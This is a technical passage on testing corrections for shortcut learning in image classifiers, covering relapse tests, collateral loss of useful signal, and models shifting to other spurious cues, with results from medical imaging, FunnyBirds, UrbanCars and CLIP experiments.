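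Zhang and colleagues also prove that the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss can't be much larger than a multiple of the distance between its groups' activations. Bringing the groups' activations together therefore guarantees a small gap, but it isn't the only way to get one. DFR, for example, leaves the activations unchanged and still reaches worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, according to figures quoted in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026).

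Vitry and colleagues' experiments show that finding the artifact's direction does not guarantee a successful correction. They split a network's activations into concept directions without using artifact labels, then looked for directions that would have to change to correct the network's mistakes. Suppressing these directions raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. But the CelebA directions corresponded only weakly to gender, the labelled shortcut, and may have captured related features such as hair length and make-up.

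The result was the opposite on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the digit. The directions matched the known colour shortcut well, but suppressing them lowered average worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find them. Suppressing the same number of random directions did even more harm, so the chosen directions were not arbitrary. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape shared directions, so suppressing one damaged the other. A model may therefore be using an artifact even if suppressing the artifact's direction lowers worst-group accuracy.

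### Shortcut testing in medical images

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how much information a network encodes about an attribute such as age, instead of trying to remove it all. They train the network to diagnose a disease while a second head predicts age from the same features. Strengthening the second head's training signal makes the network encode more about age, and reversing the signal makes it encode less. The researchers train many such networks and check whether performance differs more between age groups when the networks encode more about age.

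Suppose a probe's AUC for age ranges from 0.60 to 0.95 across the networks. If the gap in sensitivity between older and younger patients rises from 2 to 12 points over that range, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays near 8 points throughout, it probably has another cause, such as a disease that is harder to see in older patients. Brown and colleagues applied the test to X-rays and skin images and found cases in which a shortcut did not explain the difference in performance.

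The test is particularly useful for attributes that testers can't easily edit in an image, such as race, sex and age. Networks trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays produce features from which another classifier can predict these attributes. Some researchers worried that the networks used this information to make diagnoses, which might explain why error rates differ between groups of patients. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that training a new classifier on the features can't show whether the network uses the information.

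They proposed combining several kinds of evidence. Resampling the test set gives the patient groups a similar mix of ages and diseases, which removes some explanations other than a shortcut for different error rates. Training on disease and patient attributes together, and inspecting the features, shows whether the directions that separate sick from healthy patients also separate the groups. Differences in error rates remained after resampling, so the mix of patients did not explain all of them. The remaining differences could still have causes other than a shortcut, such as differences in the quality of the diagnostic labels.

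Shortcut testing can be hard to interpret because forcing a network to encode less about age can also remove signs of disease that vary with age, and the performance gap may change for that reason. Results for chest drains are easier to interpret, because a model meant to find untreated patients has no legitimate use for drains. Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen X-ray network, using data in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, against 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced data. Penalizing reliance on the drain's direction closed most of this gap, although the frozen features still contained exactly as much information about drains. Each group had only 25 test patients, so each of these accuracies has a margin of error of almost 20 points.

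### When leftover information matters

Leftover information is harmless if the model's weights never change and its output doesn't depend on that information for any input it will receive. Either condition can fail after deployment.

Training a new head is the simplest way to bring the shortcut back. Hospitals and companies often reuse a network's features for another task or refit its last layer on local data, where the artifact may still predict the label. *LEACE*, for example, erased gender from the representations of short biographies used to predict people's professions. The typical difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised the difference to 0.158, undoing about 65% of the improvement, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. The erasure had made the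 average representations of men and women equal over all professions combined, but the averages could still differ within a profession.

Further training of the earlier layers can restore information even after it has been successfully erased. Fel and colleagues studied this in a small artificial network. They projected out an unwanted feature and continued training, refitting the projection at regular intervals. With 20 or more training steps between refits, the network encoded the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could easily find. With 10 or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe predicted the feature almost perfectly. Immediately after another linear erasure, the network's accuracy was 80%. It could have reached at most 65.2% without the feature, so it must have been using the feature in a nonlinear form.

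This happens because relying on the shortcut still reduces the loss on the training data. When the projection blocks one route, ordinary training strengthens any other route that reduces the loss. Anyone who fine-tunes a corrected model therefore has to repeat the tests for reliance, even if the projection or penalty stays in place.

Unusual inputs can also reactivate information that the model seems to ignore. Suppose a layer encodes the size of a patch as s, and the head adds nothing to the score when s is below 1.5 but adds 3(s − 1.5) above that. If every patch in the correction and test data has a size between 0 and 1, the model passes every test of reliance, but a patch of size 2.5 would raise the score by 3 points. Detecting patches at this layer with a probe doesn't show that such a threshold exists, but it is a reason to test larger, brighter and more numerous patches than the archive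 contains.

### The relapse test

A relapse test measures how easily the shortcut can return. The tester retrains the corrected model's head on the original biased data, then compares how quickly it starts relying on the shortcut again with how quickly a model that never had the shortcut comes to rely on it.

1. Take the corrected model, the uncorrected model, a sham-corrected model and a reference model trained on data without the correlation.
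2. Freeze the layers below the head in each model, and fit a new head on the same balanced data, so that all four start with little reliance on the artifact.
3. Continue training each head on the original biased data, with the same images, image order and learning rate.
4. At regular intervals, add the artifact to a fixed set of test images and record the flip rate and scaled score change.
5. Repeat the process with several random seeds.

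The toy model shows the two extremes. If the frozen layer contains both x and a, the head will eventually return to an artifact weight of 2.94 and a flip rate of about 67%. If the layer contains only x, the flip rate will stay at zero no matter how long training continues.

Most real corrections fall between these extremes. For them, the speed of relapse and the final flip rate measure different things. Suppose a correction shrinks the artifact's signal in the activations to a tenth of its size. A weight ten times as large in the head can compensate, so the final flip rate may be the same. But the gradient for that weight is also a tenth as large, and the weight multiplies a signal a tenth as large, so early in training the artifact's effect on the score grows about a hundred times more slowly. A short test would make the correction look permanent, so training has to continue until the flip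 rate levels off or reaches the number of steps a future user might plausibly run.

The reference model will often learn the shortcut too, because a network pretrained on ordinary photographs can represent coloured shapes without having seen a skin patch. Suppose the reference's flip rate reaches 30% after 1,000 steps. If the corrected model takes about as long to reach 30%, it is no more prone to the shortcut than a model that never had it. If it takes only 100 steps, it still contains usable information from the original shortcut.

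If a model was corrected by last-layer retraining, retraining its head on the biased data with the original settings will restore the shortcut in full, because its frozen features are identical to those of the uncorrected model. The relapse test is more informative for corrections that change the features, such as CNC or retraining on edited images. If future users are likely to fine-tune the whole network, the tester should also run a version with every layer unfrozen. A rapid relapse in this test is acceptable for a hospital that installs a fixed model, but not for a company whose customers will fine-tune the model on their own archives.

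## Measuring what useful signal the correction destroyed

Removing an artifact from a network's activations can also remove signs of disease, which is called collateral loss. The model may then pass every test of reliance on the artifact and still miss patients it used to find.

Accuracy also falls when a correction works perfectly, because part of the old accuracy came from the shortcut. In the toy model, this expected loss is almost 12 points. Testers have to subtract it from the total drop before they attribute the rest to damage from the correction.

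A correction can destroy useful signal in two ways. The direction it removes may overlap with the direction of a useful feature. Or the same feature may be an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognizes horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdles also weakens the model's response to stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

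### Overlap in the toy model

In the toy model with score 2x + 3a, the head has the weights (2, 3) for the true signal x and the artifact a. A CAV that matches the artifact exactly is (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves (2, 0). Suppose the CAV is instead v = (0.3, 0.954), about 17 degrees off. Ignoring the constant that P-ClArC adds, the weights become

(2, 3) − 3.46 · (0.3, 0.954) ≈ (0.96, −0.30)

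where 3.46 is the dot product of the weights and v. The weight on the true signal has halved, and the artifact now counts as evidence against the label it used to support. The average over the groups is 83.0%, barely below the 84.1% of a clean removal, so only the separate group accuracies reveal the reversal.

A CAV tilts like this when the artifact and the label are correlated in the images used to fit it. The table shows the pattern-CAV for three degrees of correlation.

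| Artifact agrees with label | Direction removed | Remaining score | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | (0, 1) | 2x | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 66% of cases | (0.30, 0.95) | 0.96x − 0.30a | 75.3% | 90.6% |
| 95% of cases | (0.67, 0.74) | −0.39x + 0.35a | 46.0% | 2.9% |

In the last row, a CAV fitted to the biased training data reverses the sign of the true signal, and the model does worse than guessing. Fitting the CAV within a single class gives (0, 1) and avoids the problem.

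P-ClArC can leave a constant in the score that lowers accuracy and looks like lost signal. The method moves every image to the average position of artifact-free images, but the uncorrected model had also learned to treat the artifact's absence as evidence. If a = −1 when the artifact is absent, even a perfect CAV leaves the score 2x − 3. The model then recognizes only 30.9% of cases with y = +1, but 99.4% of those with y = −1. It still ranks cases exactly as 2x would, so resetting the decision threshold reverses the drop in accuracy. Testers should therefore report AUC as well as accuracy.

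### Reactive Model Correction

Bareeva and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of collateral loss from projection. They compared plain P-ClArC with the reactive version, which edits activations only when the model predicts a class associated with the artifact, when a detector finds the artifact, or when both conditions hold. On ISIC2019, they corrected for coloured patches, skin markings and light reflections together. The table gives accuracy and F1 score on images without these artifacts, in percent.

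| Network | Uncorrected | Plain projection | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 79.4 | 61.0 / 21.5 | 83.0 / 79.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 73.2 | 63.8 / 30.9 | 79.2 / 73.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 51.5 / 8.5 | 84.4 / 81.2 |

With plain projection, ResNet18 lost 22 points of accuracy but 58 points of F1, which suggests that it had largely stopped recognizing the rarer classes. EfficientNet-B0 did even worse, with 51.5% accuracy and an F1 of 8.5%. A model that gives every lesion the same label and is right 51.5% of the time would get exactly that F1, because it would score 68% on that class and zero on the other seven. The corrected network was therefore probably calling every lesion an ordinary mole. Without AUCs, we can't tell how much of this was lost signal and how much was a shifted decision threshold.

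The reflection direction also responded to pale skin and white patches in images without reflections. Projecting it out therefore changed how the network represented skin that had no artifact on it.

A second experiment used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated bird images. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, so the networks learned to predict class 1 from the box. The table gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy on images with the box, and artifact relevance, all in percent.

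| Version | ResNet18: clean / box / relevance | VGG16: clean / box / relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 98.8 / 12.1 / 28.6 | 98.8 / 27.3 / 22.7 |
| Plain projection | 40.1 / 100 / 17.9 | 59.9 / 0.0 / 11.8 |
| Reactive, by predicted class | 40.1 / 100 / 18.4 | 98.8 / 27.3 / 11.3 |
| Reactive, by detected artifact | 97.6 / 97.0 / 18.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 / 9.9 |

Projection cut VGG16's artifact relevance from 22.7% to 11.8%, but its accuracy on images with the box fell from 27.3% to zero. Its accuracies and F1 scores match those of a network that assigns every bird to class 1, and ResNet18's match those of a network that assigns every bird to class 0. All the test images with a box show class 0 birds, so VGG16 got them all wrong and ResNet18 got them all right, although neither network was telling the classes apart any more.

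In the reactive results for VGG16, the class condition triggers the projection whenever the network predicts class 1, and the projected network predicts class 1 again. Because no prediction changes, clean accuracy stays the same, while artifact relevance falls by half. A tester who looked only at those two numbers would mistake this for an ideal correction.

ResNet18 with the artifact detector reached 97.6% accuracy on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. But the projected network seems to predict class 0 for every image, so the correction may only have replaced "a box means class 1" with "a box means class 0". Testing the corrected model on class 1 birds with a box would show whether this happened.

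Reactive correction leaves clean images unchanged unless it triggers by mistake, so accuracy on them mainly measures how rarely that happens. The correction can still destroy useful signal in images that contain the artifact. In another version of FunnyBirds, with ten classes and ten background objects that appeared only with class 0, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with those objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5% under both conditions. Some of the original accuracy came from the shortcut, but 1.5% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. One object's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of one of the bird classes.

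The correction may also fail to trigger. With reflections pasted onto every ISIC2019 test image, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with plain projection and 27.4% with both conditions. The detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out examples, but it probably missed many of the pasted reflections. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make mistakes, that choosing a condition isn't always straightforward, and that suppressing a single direction may not remove all of the artifact's influence.

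### Why probes include task features

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe that maximizes the margin can use signs of disease even when the artifact alone lets it separate the images perfectly. The margin is the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. The probe will use a task feature if it helps to separate those examples, even when this doesn't improve accuracy.

For example, suppose the first coordinate represents a sign of disease and the second represents the artifact. Images with the artifact lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and images without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone separates the two groups perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally also separates them perfectly, but with a margin of 1.41, so the probe learns the mixed direction.

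Projecting out a mixed direction blends the two features, and later projections can't separate them. Iterative nullspace projection, which removes one probe's direction after another, can therefore erase everything. Kumar and colleagues tested it on text classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept. It reduced a classifier that looked for contradictions between sentences to random guessing unless the concept and the label were uncorrelated. The stronger the correlation, the faster the useful signal disappeared.

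Stopping the correction as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial text dataset where the concept agreed with the label in 80% of cases, accuracy began to drop at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the correction.

Testers can expose this kind of damage by applying the correction to a reference model. They first have to refit the CAV to the reference model's activations, because its concept directions may differ from those in the original model.

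### Methods that try to protect the task

A tilted CAV can be correct, because the network may store the artifact along a direction that overlaps with a useful one. Adding a patch would then shift the activations by (0.3, 0.954). Projecting out that direction would remove the patch completely and remove little of the useful signal. If ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, the useful direction keeps √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 95% for ρ = 0.3 and 44% for ρ = 0.9.

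Removing the shortcut's direction destroys all of the useful signal when the two directions lie on the same line. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained 30 small networks that stored two features in opposite directions. Removing one feature's direction raised the mean squared error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044.

If the directions differ at all, an oblique projection can delete one and leave the other intact. But Samanta and colleagues show that it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The projection also amplifies any noise in those activations.

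Two papers on removing concepts from image generators, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), describe another approach, which subtracts any part of the unwanted direction that lies along the directions to be kept before projecting. In the toy model, this turns (0.3, 0.954) into (0, 1). The correction is perfect if the tilt came from correlated data, but if the artifact really shifts the activations by (0.3, 0.954), a shift of 0.3 remains along the direction that the head uses for diagnosis. Testers can find out which case applies by adding the artifact to images and measuring how the activations move.

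*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) fits many CAVs together and penalizes overlap between them. The paper tests this on a VGG16 that recognized blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. Half of the portraits with a timestamp also got a white box, compared with 10% of the rest. P-ClArC with an ordinary CAV improved accuracy slightly on portraits with a timestamp but lowered it significantly on clean ones. With a CAV fitted using the overlap penalty, accuracy was high on both. This case suits the method best, because the timestamp and box were separate objects that merely occurred together. The method needs labels for every concept it is meant to protect, and too strong a penalty produces directions that no longer match their concepts.

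*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which prevents any linear probe from detecting a concept while leaving the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. In biased data, however, some of that covariance comes from the shortcut. When SPLICE is fitted to the toy model's training data, it leaves only multiples of x − 0.9a, the same overcorrected quantity as LEACE, and stretches some activations by a factor of 9.5. It removes only a when fitted to balanced data.

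Holstege and colleagues also prove that if the last layer is refitted without regularization, every projection that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore improve on the others only when the last layer stays frozen or is refitted with a penalty on large weights. Refitting can't recover signal that a projection has deleted.

### Uneven losses across groups

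Accuracy can fall even when removing the shortcut leaves all the useful features intact. Khani and Liang explain why in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the data don't show the effect of z₂. Training favours the smallest weights that fit the data. Without s, the model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With s, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer than 0 to the true coefficient of 2, so removing s increases the error. For other values of α, removing s does not increase the error.

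Removing the feature can therefore help some groups and hurt others, and balancing the data doesn't guarantee an improvement. Khani and Liang trained networks on 1,000 CelebA portraits to recognize lipstick, with and without a label for earrings as an extra input.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
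| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings fell by almost 11 points. Some of this loss was avoidable. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2% when a model without the earrings input was trained on the original model's labels for 50,000 more portraits.

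### Testing for collateral loss

1. Collect new artifact-free images of every class, as well as images with the artifact in every class.
2. Run the uncorrected, corrected, sham-corrected and reference models on them. Also apply the correction to the reference model.
3. For each class, report accuracy and AUC, and count the predictions that the correction fixed and those it broke.
4. Ask specialists to mark recognized signs of disease without seeing any model's output, then compute sensitivity separately for the cases that show each sign.

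The uncorrected model may use an artifact's absence as evidence, so artifact-free images aren't neutral. A skin-lesion model that associates patches with benign lesions will be more likely to predict "malignant" when there is no patch. A successful correction may therefore lower its sensitivity on artifact-free melanomas, which makes the reference model a better standard than the uncorrected one.

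Suppose sensitivity on those melanomas is 88% before correction, 79% after it, 87% after the sham and 86% for the reference. Judging by the reference, two of the nine points lost came from the shortcut and seven are collateral loss. This split assumes the reference was trained on enough images to be a fair comparison. The sham lowered sensitivity by one point, so most of the damage is specific to the direction removed.

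Counting the predictions that the correction fixes and breaks makes small losses easier to detect. If the correction breaks 14 of 200 melanoma diagnoses and fixes 4, the net loss is five percentage points. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

Breaking the results down by disease sign matters because the correction may harm detection only of signs that resemble the artifact. For example, correcting for light reflections might affect only lesions with white areas, and correcting for chest drains might make the thin edge of a collapsed lung harder to detect. If 10% of cases depend on such a sign and the model misses half of them after the correction, overall sensitivity falls by at most five points.

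Two corrections have to be equally strong to compare the damage they do fairly, just as a sham has to move the activations as far as the real correction does. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied models in which an expert can correct a misread concept, such as the outline of a breast lump. These corrections occasionally do harm, which some training methods reduce. In a bird-recognition experiment, one of these methods appeared better than ordinary training because its model responded less to corrections. Once Lai and colleagues rescaled both models' responses to cause equal harm, the two had almost the same average results.

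For shortcut corrections, the equivalent is to adjust each correction's strength until all of them leave the same flip rate on injected images, then compare their collateral loss. Otherwise, a correction that barely does anything will look the safest.

When a feature is valid for some classes, testers should report results for those classes separately, including on images that also contain the artifact. For the horse model, that means testing zebras with and without hurdles. A correction that triggers only when the model predicts "horse" doesn't affect zebras the model already recognizes. But if the model mistakes a zebra beside a hurdle for a horse, the correction suppresses the stripes that could have helped the model identify the zebra.

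### Attributes that are also risk factors

Age can be both a shortcut and real evidence. Suppose 10% of suspicious moles in older patients and 2% of those in younger patients are malignant, but the figures in the training archive are 50% and 5% because of how hospitals contributed images. For two moles that look the same, the real difference in risk is

ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.7

in log-odds, while the archive teaches a difference of 2.9. An ideal correction would remove the excess of 1.2 and keep the rest. A correction that removes age entirely would underestimate the risk for older patients, yet it would get a perfect score on any test that demands a flip rate of zero.

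In a parallel case from language models, Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly Llama models associate professions with "he" rather than "she". They separated gender stereotypes ("plumber") from gender that is part of a word's meaning ("waiter" and "waitress"). The table shows how much a one-point rise in the stereotype score or the meaning score multiplies the odds of "he" in Llama 2 7B, where 1 means no effect.

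| Version | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

Both methods slightly reversed the stereotype. LEACE weakened the factual association, while SPLICE made it much stronger, so protecting a useful signal can also distort it.

For a medical model, it may be safer to remove age from the image analysis and add it back as a separate input, with a weight taken from population data. Doctors can then see how much age contributes and change the weight if their patients differ from that population. Testers would check that changing the recorded age shifts the log-odds by the intended amount, here 1.7, and that changing only the visible signs of age in the image has no effect. This approach still removes too much if those signs carry information beyond the patient's age, as sun-damaged skin does about skin cancer risk.

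The right target also depends on what the model is for. Pahde and colleagues note that pacemakers are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts. A model that estimates a patient's overall risk of heart disease could reasonably use the pacemaker, but one meant to judge the size of the heart from its outline should ignore it.

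## Checking whether the model moved to another shortcut

Even if a correction ends a model's reliance on one artifact and leaves the useful signal intact, the model may fail as often as before because it now relies on another shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) demonstrated this with a network that tells cats from dogs. Every training photograph carried four artifacts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi corrected for some or all of them by retraining the network on images in which the chosen artifacts varied at random. The table shows how far the score moved when each artifact was switched.

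| Artifacts corrected | Patch | Tint | Border | Grating | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.52 | 3.56 | 7.37 | 3.56 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Patch | 0.14 | 2.56 | 5.65 | 3.66 | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Patch, border | 0.10 | 2.95 | 0.30 | 6.12 | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| Patch, border, tint | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 6.05 | 95.6% | 2.9% |
| All four | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 73.0% | 70.9% |

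Correcting for the patch reduced its effect by 98%, but the network still got almost every image wrong in its worst group. Someone who tested only the patch would miss this. Even after three corrections, worst-group accuracy was 2.9%. The scale of the scores varies between training runs, so it is safer to compare scores within a row than down a column.

### Why another shortcut takes over

Suppose the toy model has a second artifact b, which also agrees with the label in 95% of cases, independently of a. The score is 2x + 3a + 3b, which becomes 2x + 3b after a perfect correction for a.

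| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Both artifacts agree with the label | >99.9% | 99.4% |
| Only a conflicts | 84.1% | 99.4% |
| Only b conflicts | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| Both conflict | 2.3% | 30.9% |

Accuracy falls by 53 points in cases where only b conflicts, although b has the same weight as before. Artifact a used to cancel b's misleading effect in those cases, but it no longer does after the correction. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. The flip rate for b also rises, from 48.9% to 68.5% on a test set with equal groups. Only the scaled score change, which is 1.5 before and after the correction, correctly shows that reliance on b stayed the same.

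Retraining can increase the model's reliance on another artifact. Suppose instead that b matches a in 90% of cases and carries no information about the label beyond what a provides. For example, a might be a chest drain and b the dressing that usually accompanies it. While a is available, the best weight for b is zero, so a test before the correction would show the model ignoring dressings. Once a is gone, b still agrees with the label in 86% of cases, and its best weight becomes ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.8. Switching b then changes 43.5% of predictions.

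An easy shortcut can also hinder a model from learning the real task. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small network and an artificial task, that a simple spurious feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. After a correction removes one shortcut, such a model may have little left to rely on except another shortcut.

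### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, the standard benchmark for this problem, when most research on corrections assumed a single shortcut. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside it. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and farm animals at the same rates. The two cues are independent within each class, so both conflict with the label in only 0.25% of images.

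Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training mix of groups. They then measured how far it dropped when only the background was uncommon for the car, when only the other object was uncommon, and when both were. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drops in percentage points. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group.

| Training | Accuracy | Drop: background | Drop: object | Drop: both |
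|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the drop for the other. Li and colleagues interpreted this as increased reliance on the other cue and named the pattern after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided this pattern by training a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and combining the layers' outputs.

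Methods that guess the shortcut from a model's early mistakes had the same problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong. After one pass through the data, a standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The object drop grew to 13.3 points when JTT used the one-pass network to find mistakes, and the background drop grew to 23.3 points when it used the two-pass network.

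A larger drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model relies more on the other shortcut. In the toy model, switching to an uncommon object lowered accuracy on common backgrounds by about 13 points with standard training and about 29 points with Group DRO and background labels. On uncommon backgrounds, the drop was 54 points with standard training and 52 with Group DRO. The object therefore mattered more only where the background had previously helped, which is what would happen if the model had lost that help.

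Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found a clearer case. JTT increased the object drop from 10.1 to 16.4 points, but the share of predictions that changed when only the object was swapped fell from 18.0% to 13.7%. Accuracy when both cues were uncommon rose from 37% to 76%. A tester who looked only at the object drop would have concluded that JTT increased the model's reliance on the object.

### PRISM on frozen CLIP features

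In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) used UrbanCars to test corrections to features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They kept CLIP frozen and trained a linear classifier on its features, with and without a correction.

One of the corrections was PRISM, a debiasing method unrelated to the chest X-ray editor of the same name. PRISM gives a language model only the class names and prompts it to list attributes that might mislead a classifier. It then generates scene descriptions in which the class and those attributes vary independently, and learns a projection that maps descriptions differing only in an attribute close together. PRISM-mini skips the learning and just projects out the attribute directions. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the groups in which both cues conflict with the label.

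| Correction | Overall accuracy | Worst, background uncommon | Worst, object uncommon | Worst, both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.18% | 68.55% | 65.32% | 38.71% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 32.30% | 33.10% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, told the true cues | 67.94% | 49.20% | 45.20% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 52.40% | 51.60% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, told the true cues | 76.61% | 56.45% | 57.26% | 20.97% |

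Both corrections did worse than no correction, even when Mertia and colleagues supplied the true cues. The test set has 500 images, or about 62 per group, according to the benchmark's supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). The scores of 38.71%, 17.74% and 3.23% therefore correspond to 24, 11 and 2 correct images. These counts are enough to show that PRISM did worse than the plain classifier, but not to rank PRISM against PRISM-mini when both are given the true cues.

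The first of two explanations Mertia and colleagues offer is that the language model proposed the wrong attributes. It could predict that pickup trucks appear on country roads, but not which objects had been added, because those reflect how the dataset was built. Naming the true cues improved the results, which supports this as a partial explanation.

Their second explanation is that the two cues overlap in CLIP's features. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the cues' directions, which they derived from text after removing the class-related part. They infer that removing one direction leaves part of the other, and that the classifier shifts to relying on what is left. They call this "a likely reason" but didn't measure the classifier's reliance on either cue before and after the correction.

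The overlap between the two directions is a weak explanation by itself. Their cosine is 0.58, so removing one leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or 81%, of the other's length. If they were at right angles, all of it would remain, so overlap reduces what is left. Projecting out both directions leaves nothing along either one, whatever the angle between them, yet PRISM-mini still reached only 20.97% when given both cues. The directions derived from text may miss much of how the cues appear in images.

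Accuracy fell for both cues and overall, whereas a shift from one cue to the other should also have improved accuracy where the first cue conflicts. This suggests that the corrections removed true signal, a possibility Mertia and colleagues also raise. They could test this by refitting the classifier on corrected features from a set with equal groups, where neither cue predicts the label. If accuracy remained low, the correction had probably destroyed information about the cars, but if it recovered, the classifier had probably been relying on what remained of the cues.

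CLIP's original features contain the necessary information. Mertia and colleagues' method learns a linear map that pushes apart very similar images from different classes, because 94.8% of the pairs it selects share at least one cue. A linear classifier on the mapped features reached 81.18% in the worst group with both cues uncommon.

### Testing several artifacts

1. Before the correction, list every other known cue. For skin lesions, the list might include ink, rulers, hair and dark corners as well as coloured patches. For chest drains, it might include other tubes, dressings and the view.
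2. Label the test images for each cue and cross the cues with the diagnosis to form groups. Record how many images each group contains, including the empty ones.
3. Make paired edits that change one cue at a time, and run them through the uncorrected, corrected and sham-corrected models.
4. For each cue, compute the signed scaled score change and the flip rate. Do this separately for images where the corrected artifact agrees with the label and images where it conflicts.
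5. Report the largest increase in reliance beside the intended decrease, along with accuracy in every group.
6. If another cue has taken over, correct for both together and repeat the test.

Suppose the scaled score change falls from 1.5 to 0.1 for patches, rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for ink and stays at 0.3 for rulers. Testers should report that reliance on patches fell by 1.4 and that the largest increase was 0.4, for ink. They should then measure the ink effect again on new images and compare it with the sham's.

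The signs matter because a cue can hurt accuracy without the model exploiting it. *BiasFlow* (2026) measures how much two groups' changes in accuracy differ when a cue's direction is projected out of the features. The paper acknowledges that these unsigned differences can't show whether the model exploits the cue or the cue interferes with its predictions.

The list of cues may need updating after each correction. Alavi built a system that looks for shortcuts by comparing the images a model classifies most confidently with those it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. In one run on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the system identified a watermark only after the background shortcut had been corrected.

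### How groups multiply and what paired edits save

With two classes and k yes-or-no cues, there are 2^(k+1) groups. Two cues give 8 groups, five give 64 and ten give 2,048. As cues are added, the rarest groups soon have few or no examples. *GRIT* (2025) reports that each UrbanCars class has 3,610 training images in which both cues agree with the label, 190 for each cue in which only that cue conflicts, and 10 in which both conflict.

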